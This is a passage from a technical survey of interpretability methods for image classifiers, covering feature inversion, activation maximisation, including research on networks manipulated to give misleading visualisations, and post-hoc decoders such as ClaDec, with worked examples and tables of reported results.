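One reason for this behaviour is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so different patches of its output tend to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found that a much simpler untrained generator, with no trainable filters wider than one pixel, also fits a natural image much faster than it fits noise.

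For AlexNet, the deep image prior gave much clearer pictures than total variation. The difference was greatest at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation left a lot of noise but the deep image prior's pictures were often still interpretable. Ulyanov and colleagues also judged their pictures more informative than those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, which tended towards an average. Both comparisons are based on example pictures, without measurements.

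They correctly describe the results as free of the bias that comes from learning on a particular set of images. The generator hasn't been trained on pictures of lawns, so it can't colour a lawn green just because most lawns are green. But it still tends to produce smooth areas and repeated textures, and can fill gaps with them even when h contains no information about those areas.

### Recovering images from noisy features

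Onoo and colleagues used the deep image prior to measure how far they could move an image's features and still recover the image. They tested VGG19 and two networks that are not classifiers, CLIP and DINOv2, using 64 ImageNet photographs selected at random before the analysis. CLIP learned to match images to text, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

For each photograph they recorded the features at several layers, added Gaussian noise, and ran 10,000 steps of optimisation towards the noisy features. They set the noise to move the features by a chosen correlation distance c, using the approximation

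σ² = Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and Var(h) is the variance of the features. At c = 0.7, the movement that VGG19's lower and middle layers tolerated in the result described earlier, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features.

Redundancy explains much of this tolerance. VGG19's first layer computes 64 numbers for each pixel position, about 21 times as many as the image contains. Usually no image produces the noisy features exactly, so the search finds an image whose features are close to them, and errors in different features largely cancel. Similarly, averaging a hundred readings of one pixel, each with a typical error of 3, reduces the typical error to 0.3.

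Deeper layers tolerated much less noise. For VGG19's five blocks of convolutional layers, the table shows the largest movement from which Onoo and colleagues could still recover the image to within a correlation distance of 0.1. The last column is their formula applied to each average.

| Features | Largest movement (average ± standard deviation) | Noise variance, relative to the features |
|---|---|---|
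| Block 1, first layer | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 27 times |
| Block 2, first layer | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 20 times |
| Block 3, first layer | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 13 times |
| Block 4, first layer | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 1.8 times |
| Block 5, first layer | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.3 times |
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 1.2 times |

At block 4 the results varied widely between photographs. At block 5 many photographs must have tolerated little or no noise, since the smallest movement tested was 0.1. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 gave results like those of VGG19, but in CLIP only the lower layers did.

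The last row is a control for the deep image prior, which removes noise by itself. Onoo and colleagues added noise directly to the photographs and fitted the generator to them. The generator could still recover the photographs after a movement of up to 0.32, far less than was possible with the first three blocks of VGG19, so the prior alone can't explain the results for those blocks. They also report that the main finding holds when the search adjusts pixels directly, without the generator.

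Two smaller comparisons are less convincing. Eight correctly classified photographs tolerated more noise than eight misclassified ones, particularly in later layers, but the sample is very small. Four images of random noise tolerated none at any layer. Onoo and colleagues connect this to how well the network has learned each kind of image, but the generator tends not to produce noise, so the search might have failed on the noise images with any network.

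### Whether matching features identifies an image

Onoo and colleagues chose this method because they believe inversion will retrieve any information about the input that is present in the features. Their own results with CLIP suggest that this claim is too strong. With the deep image prior, searches through CLIP were unstable and often ended in an image of a single colour. Such an image is poor evidence that CLIP's features contain nothing else, because the search itself may have failed.

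Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes the more basic objection that many images can satisfy the matching condition, so the starting point, the regulariser and the path of the search determine which one is found. In the two-pixel example, a search can likewise recover the sum exactly and still leave it unclear which part of the result came from h.

Shu tested this on 16 photographs, using the features from the last block of ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier. The search took 2,000 steps from each of three starts, with a total variation penalty and jitter. Shu measured similarity by cosine, where 1 is a perfect match. The features matched well, with a cosine of 0.958, but the cosine between the pixels of the recovered and original images was only 0.035. The average cosine between images recovered from different starts was 0.101.

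The depth of the layer can explain most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the near-perfect recoveries from VGG19. ResNet18's last block outputs 25,088 numbers, a sixth as many as the image contains, while VGG19's early layers output many times more than the image contains. Onoo and colleagues' recoveries also became fragile in the deeper layers. Matching the features of an early layer can come close to determining the image, but I think Shu is right that matching features near the end of a classifier doesn't.

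### Using the original image to choose the inverse

Shu's alternative changes the question. Instead of looking for any image that would produce h, it estimates what h corresponds to in the particular image that did produce it. It therefore needs the original image, and works as follows:

1. Run the original image through the network and record the features at several points along the way. Also keep the local derivatives, which describe how each stage's output would respond to a small change in its input for this image.
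2. Choose the features to explain. They can be a whole layer, or only some channels or positions, with the rest set to zero.
3. Send these features back one stage by backpropagation, using the local derivatives. The result measures sensitivity and is not yet an estimate of the earlier features.
4. Convert it into an estimate with a matrix fitted in advance by least squares, usually on 4,096 images.
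5. Send the estimate forward through the same derivatives and compare it with the features that step 3 started from. Send the difference back, and use a second fitted matrix to correct the estimate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, one stage at a time, until the estimate reaches the pixels.

Each stage needs its own matrices, but they work for new images and for different choices of features without further fitting.

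The local derivatives are computed at the original image, so they can contain information that h has lost. Suppose h is the larger of two pixels, as in max pooling, and the original image is (4, 1). Then h = 4, which doesn't show which pixel was larger. But only the first pixel affects h, so the local derivatives are 1 and 0, and sending 4 backwards gives (4, 0). If the original image is (1, 4) instead, h is still 4, but the derivatives are 0 and 1 and the result is (0, 4).

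On the 16 ResNet18 photographs, Shu's method reached a pixel cosine of 0.939, compared with 0.035 for the search. Shu notes that the comparison is not strictly matched, because only one of the methods uses the original image. On 1,024 photographs, the method reached 0.938 for ResNet18, 0.702 for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and 0.504 for Swin-T, another vision transformer. The correction in step 5 mattered most for the transformers. Without it, the cosine for ViT-B/32 fell from 0.702 to 0.312.

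To test where the picture comes from, Shu took the features of one image, A, and sent them back through the local derivatives computed for another image, B. On ResNet18, the output looked like B (pixel cosine 0.939) and hardly at all like A (0.034). On ViT-B/32, the features had more influence, but the output still followed the derivatives.

Shu regards this as intended, since the original image is part of the question, and does not judge an inverse by its similarity to the original. Two controls rule out simple copying: setting all the chosen features to zero gives a blank output, and different channels give different pictures. Still, the swap test shows that a sharp, accurate picture from this method is not evidence that the layer retained the image. An ordinary search has an advantage for testing retention because it never uses the original again.

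The method is better suited to comparing parts of a layer for the same image. In ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches, Shu inverted the features at one patch position at a time. On average, the chosen patch contained 42% of the resulting picture's total magnitude at layer 2, 14% at layer 8 and 6.5% at layer 14. An even spread would give 2%. The features at a given position therefore seem to depend on more of the image in deeper layers.

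### Running costs

| Method | Work for each picture | Reported time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | About 300 steps | Seconds for shallow layers, minutes for deep ones, on an ordinary processor | None |
| Deep image prior (Ulyanov and colleagues) | Fitting a new generator | Several minutes on a graphics processor | None |
| Noisy features (Onoo and colleagues) | 10,000 steps | About 20 minutes for ten noise levels run in parallel | None |
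| Search used for comparison by Shu | 2,000 steps | 24.4 seconds | None |
| Source-grounded inversion (Shu) | One pass back through the network | 0.14 seconds | Fitting matrices, usually on 4,096 images |

The times come from different hardware, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. In those rows, Shu's method is about 176 times faster per picture, not counting the initial fitting, which an engineer must repeat whenever the network's weights change. The fitted matrices also take up 0.83 GiB for ResNet18 and 15.5 GiB for ConvNeXt-B, a larger classifier.

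For one or two pictures, an ordinary search is simpler and needs no preparation. The total time grows with every image, layer and restart, so inverting five layers of 100 photographs from three starts takes 1,500 searches, or about ten hours at 24.4 seconds each. A decoder trained on the frozen features also avoids repeated searches, and once trained it doesn't need the original image.

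## Searching for images that excite a unit or class

Activation maximisation starts from a part of the network, rather than from the features of one image as feature inversion does. A researcher picks a unit and searches for the image that makes its output as large as possible, so the result describes that unit.

### How the search works

The researcher first chooses a score, a(x), that the network computes for an image x. The score can be the output of one unit, a class score, or the average output of a channel, which is one convolutional filter applied across the whole image. It can also measure how closely the features align with a chosen direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses directions that represent concepts such as "pool table" and "horse".

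The next step is to search for the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x), where R is a regulariser, as in inversion. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels in the same way, but to raise this value instead of lowering a mismatch. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) used 2,000 steps.

To visualise a class, researchers typically maximise its raw score rather than its softmax probability, as *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) explains. The probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.67. Lowering the other two scores by 2 raises it to 0.94, although the image contains no more evidence of the first class.

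### The best image for a linear unit

A linear unit shows how this search differs from inversion. Its output is a = w·x, the sum of the pixel values x, each multiplied by its weight in w. Doubling every pixel value doubles the output, so the search needs a limit, such as a fixed length for x (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The output is then largest when x is w rescaled to that length.

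Suppose an image has two pixels, measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative, and the weights are w = (3, 4). Among images of length 5, the one with the highest output is (3, 4), which gives 25. This answer doesn't depend on which image the network has been shown.

Inversion gives a different result because it depends on the image being inverted. The image (5, 0) has an output of 15, and the only other image of length 5 with that output is (−1.4, 4.8). If the image is (0, 5) instead, the output is 20, and the candidates are (0, 5) and (4.8, 1.4). None of these four is the image that excites the unit most.

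For a linear unit with weight vector w, the image found by activation maximisation gives the direction of w and the unit's output gives its size, which is enough to predict the unit's response to any other image. Units deep in a real network are not linear, so the best image may reveal little about how they respond to other images.

### How the remedies shape the picture

Without a regulariser, the search often produces fine-grained patterns like those in adversarial images. These patterns excite the unit strongly but don't resemble anything it responds to in photographs.

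Adding a regulariser R(x) to the search also affects what the picture shows. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising a(x) − R(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)). Using the regulariser therefore amounts to assuming that images occur in proportion to exp(−R(x)). If R penalises roughness, the picture will be smooth partly for that reason.

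They also note that the most probable image can be far from typical. Suppose that each of the 150,528 numbers in an image varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is plain grey, with a length of 0, but almost every image drawn from this distribution has a length close to 388.

One early remedy was to blur the image during the search, which stops fine noise from building up. But blurring also removes fine detail that the unit responds to, such as the texture of fur.

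Jitter, the random shifting that Mahendran and Vedaldi also used for inversion, requires a pattern to excite the unit in several positions. For a linear unit, this has the same effect as averaging shifted copies of the weights. Suppose the weights are averaged with a copy shifted by one pixel. If they alternate between 1 and −1 along a row, the two copies cancel. If they come in blocks of four (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), six of every eight weights stay the same. Jitter therefore favours patterns that are broad compared with the shifts. Random rotation and scaling similarly favour patterns that work at several angles and sizes, so they can hide how selective a unit is about angle and size.

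Another approach is to describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so the program can rescale the waves to make broad changes easier. The search then reaches smooth images sooner, without ruling out any others.

A method called MACO goes further by fixing each wave's magnitude, or strength, at its value in a typical photograph. It searches only over the phases, which determine where each wave's peaks fall. This prevents the search from adding too much fine noise, but it also gives every picture the same mixture of coarse and fine variation, so MACO can't show that a unit prefers a plain surface. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) states that fixing the magnitudes keeps the picture within the distribution of natural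 images. That seems too strong, because the search can still use the phases to arrange edges and shapes unnaturally.

### Searching through a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these hand-written rules with a trained image generator. The generator is a decoder that turns 4,096 features from a close copy of AlexNet into realistic images. The search adjusts these 4,096 numbers, known as the latent code, and not the pixels:

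1. The generator turns the code into an image.
2. The network under study computes the chosen unit's output for that image.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through both networks to the code.
4. The program changes the code to raise the output, while keeping each number within a range based on real photographs.

The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, but the search can only return images that the generator can produce. The generator produced poor images of human and animal faces, for example. The images were also worse when the network under study had a different architecture from the one that supplied the generator's features.

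Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the picture came from the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images had shuffled quarters for the first network, swapped colour channels for the second and blurred details for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose its own colours and layouts regardless of the unit.

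The generator still influences the layout somewhat. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, generators trained on features from convolutional layers typically produced pictures with many repeated fragments, while those trained on features from fully connected layers produced more coherent objects. A picture of four robins instead of one may therefore reflect the choice of generator as well as what excites the unit.

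They also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was. So a clear image doesn't necessarily bring the unit close to its maximum activation.

### Capsule networks trained with and without a decoder

Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, applied activation maximisation to capsule networks like the one Sabour and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. They compared a network trained with a joint decoder, one trained without it, and an ordinary convolutional network. For each network they made 100 images of a digit, using the same two regularisers, a filter that removed speckle every 100 steps and a limit on the pixel values.

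| Network | Test error | Images that maximise the score for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network with decoder | 0.28% | Clear sixes with a loop and a curved tail |
| Capsule network without decoder | 0.39% | Possible traces of a six under heavy noise |
| Convolutional network | 0.49% | Vague oblong shapes in the lower half |

The results for the digit 1 were similar. The search doesn't use the decoder, so the clearer pictures must come from differences between the classifiers. This supports the objection that joint training changes the network it is meant to explain.

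Punjabi and colleagues infer that the capsule network with a decoder uses both the loop and the tail to recognise a 6. This is reasonable, because the search produced both features by raising the class score. The noisy pictures are harder to interpret. Renzulli and colleagues trained a decoder on an already trained capsule network and found that the network had kept a good deal of information about the digits' shape. A noisy picture may therefore mean only that the search reached an unnatural image before a natural one.

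The comparison also leaves out an ordinary convolutional network with a joint decoder, so the decoder's effect is known only for capsules. Punjabi and colleagues suggest testing the convolutional version in future work.

In another experiment, they changed a digit's capsule vector and searched for an image that would produce the new vector, a form of inversion they call activation matching. Starting from a 7, they could make the digit larger or smaller. With a 2, they could rotate only parts of it. These images are better evidence about the capsules than those from a decoder, because they don't depend on what a decoder has learned to produce.

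### Tests with people

One argument for synthetic images is that they separate features that occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to photographs of a lawn mower on grass, it isn't clear whether the grass matters. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image synthesized to excite the unit is better evidence that the unit responds to grass.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict what a network does. They used channels from Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and made the synthetic images with the method from Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017). Participants saw reference images, either synthetic or natural, that excited a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then had to choose which of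 two new photographs excited the channel more.

A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch reduced the channel's output as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. They recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one type of reference image.

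Guessing would give 50% in both tests. The ranges are two standard errors.

| Test | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski, first experiment (10 people) | Nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski, second experiment (23 people) | Nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | Not tested |
| Borowski, second experiment | One strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | Not tested |
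| Zimmermann | Nine strong | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% | 60 ± 3% |

The last row's natural figure also covers two variants, photographs blurred except for one patch and a mixture of natural and synthetic images.

In the first task, natural images helped people more than synthetic ones did, and people gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. Experts did no better than other participants, and choosing channels known for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

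Natural references may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. But they chose photographs that produced extremely high or low outputs, so the results may not apply to photographs that produce less extreme outputs.

The patch task is closer to the argument about the lawn mower, because success depends on knowing which part of a photograph matters. Synthetic images had no advantage there either. They raised accuracy by about seven percentage points over no references, and simple rules did nearly as well. One such rule, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, was right 63% of the time.

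Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the first kind of test. They replaced the strong references with images from the middle of the range, which contain little information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. Participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weak references.

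This probably means the 82% and 92% overstate how well people understood the channels, but it is unlikely to explain why natural images did better, because they also did better when participants saw only one strong image and no weak ones.

### Networks built to show misleading pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations look like almost anything. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut under activation maximisation.

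The circuit uses a detector, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the search. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. Let F be the output of the feather unit, D the output of the donut unit and k a large number. The new unit computes

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For example, let k = 100, F = 8 and D = 3. For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is max(0, −97) = 0 and the second is 8. The new unit therefore outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. During the search, E = 0, so the first term is 3 and the second is max(0, −92) = 0. Only the donut unit affects the output, so the search produces an image of a donut.

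Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the search for images that excite these units produce the Mona Lisa.

A second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually excite units much more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that stay inactive until the output exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, then had nearly the same visualisation, and the classifier's accuracy didn't change.

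These manipulations matter most for audits, where a company might want to hide what its network responds to. Because they don't show whether visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading, Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception V1. At every layer, they compared the features of each class's synthetic image with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

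Over the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. The features of cat photographs, for example, were about as similar to those of aeroplane or pizza photographs as to those of a synthetic cat. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might just reflect unusual colours and textures, but the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. A synthetic image can therefore get a high class score for different reasons than a photograph does.

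### What the maximum can't tell

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can learn from a unit's extremes. Suppose a person knows a unit's highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them, and wants to predict its output for another image. A guess halfway between the two outputs is off by at most half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

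A unit with one input pixel between 0 and 1 illustrates the problem. Suppose its output is 0 when the pixel is 0 and 1 when the pixel is 1. The output might rise to 0.99 almost immediately, or stay below 0.01 until the pixel is nearly 1. Even if we know that the output always rises with the pixel, we can't tell from the extremes whether a pixel of 0.5 gives about 0.99 or about 0.01.

The limit applies even to linear units if each pixel can vary separately between 0 and 1. Units with weights (3, 4) and (6, 1) both have a minimum output of 0 for the image (0, 0) and a maximum of 7 for (1, 1). For the image (1, 0), the first unit outputs 3, which is nearer the minimum, and the second outputs 6, which is nearer the maximum, so the extremes don't show even roughly how a unit responds to other images. The fixed length in the earlier example avoided this problem because different weights gave different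 best images.

These results concern worst-case guarantees, and units in real networks may be easier to predict. Borowski's participants did much better with synthetic images than with none. But the proofs mean that a better regulariser alone can't make the maximum a reliable summary of an unknown unit.

### Newer methods

Unlike earlier methods, two recent ones do not try to maximize the unit's activation or the class score. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose features have the same distribution as those of about 50 real photographs. The photographs come from the chosen class or, for a hidden unit, are cropped patches that strongly excite it.

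VITAL compares distributions by sorting the outputs of each channel. Suppose a channel outputs 5, 0, 9 and 2 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the reference values are 1, 4, 0 and 3. VITAL matches the largest output with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The targets become 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 25 + 1)/4 = 7.5. High values don't have to occur at the same positions as in the reference, but an image that repeats a pattern too often has too many of them and gets a larger error.

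VITAL's pictures were much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, which was not the network under study, identified the intended class in 67% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. Complex scenes remained difficult, and some animals had unrealistic structures.

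VITAL partly addresses the finding that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs, because it optimizes the images to produce internal features like those of photographs. Since it optimizes for this resemblance, a good result on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test would be less informative, at least at the layers VITAL matches. The images also depend on the reference photographs, so they may show what those photographs have in common as well as what the unit responds to. VITAL reduces this problem for hidden units by giving more weight to features that contribute to the unit's output.

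Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, adjusts the picture to increase the chosen feature's output, a(x). The aim is to draw images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·a(x)), where p(x) is how common an image is and β controls the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose three kinds of image make up 90%, 9% and 1% of photographs, and the feature's outputs for them are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, their shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Ordinary activation maximisation would always return the third kind, whereas this method can also show images that excite the feature less strongly.

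Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, although the two methods' pictures produced similar feature outputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

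Their ratings measure clarity, and a clear picture can still mislead people. When Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features from six networks, people were most confident about DINOv2's features. But those features ranked second to last for how well the descriptions fitted the images, and last for how well the descriptions agreed with one another.

Neither of the new methods has clearly overcome the earlier objections. The main VITAL study and the EnergyDPS ratings compare synthetic methods with one another, so they don't show that synthetic pictures help people more than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues' detector should be less reliable on more realistic pictures, but someone who controls the network could train a new detector on those pictures.

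Colin and colleagues' other test would be a good way to compare synthetic and natural images. Participants study a feature and then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to respond, so they can't succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for an ordinary classifier and 71 for DINOv2. But every participant saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the scores don't show how much the synthetic picture helped.

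## Training a decoder after the classifier is finished

A post-hoc decoder is the closest alternative to a joint decoder, since both turn the features of any image into a picture in a single pass. An engineer records a finished classifier's features for a large collection of images, then trains the decoder to reconstruct each image from its features. This training requires no labels, but each layer and each new version of the classifier needs its own decoder.

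Because the classifier stays frozen, training the decoder can't change the classifier's features, so the main objection to joint decoders doesn't apply. However, it is hard to tell which parts of a reconstruction come from h and which come from what the decoder has learned about images in general.

### What AlexNet's top layers keep

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their AlexNet decoders on ImageNet photographs and tested them on new ones. Images decoded from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, with some loss of fine detail at the higher layers. The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But the decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects even from the 1,000 class scores.

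Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches had lost both at the same depth, although their pictures were sharper. So a search can match a layer's features well and still miss information that the layer contains. Colour may affect the scores only weakly, so a search could match them closely with the wrong colour. A decoder can learn from many photographs how to use a weak signal.

A decoder can also infer colours from the content of an image, as it did for grass in greyscale photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple and decoded the class scores of all three. The decoder recovered the colours. Inference from content is an unlikely explanation here, because few of the decoder's training photographs can have shown a blue apple.

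They then set the five highest scores to zero before decoding, which changed the picture little. Keeping only those five lost most of the information. The picture therefore depends mainly on the scores of very unlikely classes. For example, a green apple might get a slightly higher score for "tennis ball" than a red one, although neither looks much like a tennis ball.

In the first two fully connected layers, nearly all the information that the decoder used was in which units were active, rather than in their exact values. When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero feature with the same positive number, the readouts stayed almost the same, especially in the first of these layers. Setting a random half of the features to zero degraded the readouts more. Networks trained as autoencoders were very sensitive to such changes.

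Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave their decoders random features not computed from any image. The decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures, so a realistic readout isn't evidence that h describes a real scene.

As a comparison, they trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, which turned the pair into an autoencoder. It reconstructed images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and with much less blur from the fully connected layers. They treat the difference between the two sets of reconstructions as an estimate of how much information AlexNet lost because it was trained to classify.

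### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos made this comparison part of the explanation. Their method, ClaDec (short for classifier-decoder), shows the input beside two readouts, one from the classifier's features and one from a reference autoencoder of the same architecture. For a set of handbags, neither readout showed the detailed texture, so the decoder may have caused that loss. Only the reference reproduced the bags' grey tones, which suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on them.

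The earlier example with brightness and shape shows why the comparison works. If a classifier's single unit stores only shape, the best readout has the right shape but only the average brightness, and its reconstruction loss is 9. A reference autoencoder with one unit stores brightness instead and has a loss of 1. Because the reference can reproduce brightness, we can attribute the missing brightness in the classifier's readout to the classifier. But the reference loses the shape, so its reconstruction isn't simply a better version of the classifier's readout.

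Schneider and Vlachos based a test on this idea. They trained one new classifier on readouts from the original classifier's features and another on readouts from the reference, then compared the new classifiers' accuracy. In the example, a new classifier could predict the shape perfectly from the readouts with a loss of 9, but not at all from those with a loss of 1.

They ran the test on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes. These are some of the results for VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier, averaged over five runs. The last layer outputs the class scores.

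| Images | Layer | Loss, classifier's features | Loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, classifier's features | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Last | 0.240 | 0.038 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Clothing | Second to last | 0.109 | 0.017 | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Clothing | Fifth to last | 0.038 | 0.002 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Digits | Last | 0.374 | 0.028 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
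| Digits | Fifth to last | 0.029 | 0.002 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Second to last | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fifth to last | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |

For clothing, the last layer's readouts have more than six times the reference's loss, so the classifier accounts for most of the missing detail. For CIFAR-100, the reference's loss is three quarters of the readouts' loss and its pictures also lack detail, so the three-picture comparison can't explain much of what is missing.

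Schneider and Vlachos claim in their abstract that readouts from a classifier capture more of the information relevant to classification than those from an autoencoder, even though they are less accurate pictures. That holds for 12 of the 15 combinations of layer and dataset they tested with VGG. It fails at the last layer for clothing and CIFAR-100, and by a very small margin at the second-to-last layer for clothing. With a ten-layer residual network, the gap at the last layer for CIFAR-100 was even larger, at 38.9% against 50.8%. They acknowledge that the last layer is an exception, which is awkward because it is the layer closest to the decision, and point out that it has few dimensions and often few active units.

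The decoder probably causes part of the problem. The original classifiers chose the class with the highest score and were right for more than 45% of CIFAR-100 images. A new classifier given pictures decoded from those scores reached only 31%, so it was missing information that the scores contained. Squared error barely penalizes a decoder for losing a small difference between two similar classes if that difference affects few pixels.

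Readouts from successive layers can also show where a mistake develops. For one handwritten 9 that the classifier misclassified as a 7, the readout from the third-to-last layer still looked roughly like a 9. At the second-to-last layer, the gap in the loop had widened, and at the last layer the readout showed a 7.

In reconstructions of a CIFAR-100 photograph of a Black girl, which the network also misclassified, the hair changed to a more common style at the third-to-last layer and the skin colour changed at the next. The reconstruction from the last layer showed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't pick up less common looks. The features may well have lost the girl's hair and skin colour, but the replacements reflect the people in the decoder's training photographs.

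### Trained and untrained encoders

Schneider and Vlachos also fitted decoders to a VGG classifier at different stages of its training. The reconstruction loss, measured on a different scale from the table's, was 5.4 before training, 6.6 after four passes through the data and 6.1 after 64, while the reference stayed at about 3.3. An untrained encoder with random weights therefore preserved more of the picture than a trained one, much as random projections did in Rathjens and Wiskott's experiments. But a new classifier's accuracy on the readouts rose from 85.0% to 89.5% over the same period.

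In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder could recover the input of each convolutional layer from that layer's output in nine ImageNet classifiers. Trained weights preserved more of the input than random weights in some architectures and less in others, so training did not have a consistent effect. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input did better than both in nearly every layer.

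They also found that the larger the decoder, the more it recovered from layers that compress their input, so a decoder's result is a lower bound on what the features contain. But in 18 of 20 cases, the simplest and the largest decoder led to the same conclusion about whether the trained or the random weights preserved more.

### Adding a classification loss

An extension of ClaDec gives the decoder a second aim, which is to draw pictures that the frozen classifier C labels correctly. For an input x with true label y and a readout x̂, the decoder minimises

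(1 − α) · Σ(x − x̂)² + α · Loss(C(x̂), y)

where the sum runs over the pixels. Unlike λ in joint training, α affects only the decoder, because the classifier stays fixed. For VGG on pictures of clothing, the results were:

| α | Reconstruction loss | New classifier's accuracy on the readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

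Setting α to 0.9 gives almost all of the gain in accuracy and increases the reconstruction loss by only 11%. As α rises, the pictures become more alike; handbag handles, for instance, become fairly uniform. At α = 1 people can't recognise anything in the pictures, yet a new classifier learns from them as well as from those made at α = 0.999. High accuracy in this test therefore doesn't mean a person can see what the classifier responds to.

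Schneider and Vlachos describe readouts with a larger α as more faithful to the classifier. This is doubtful for images that the classifier gets wrong, because the loss uses the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a shirt for a coat, the loss still trains the decoder to produce a picture that the classifier would label a shirt. Replacing y with the classifier's prediction for the original image, as the similar loss in VisCoIN does, would avoid this.

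### Parts of a layer and parts of an image

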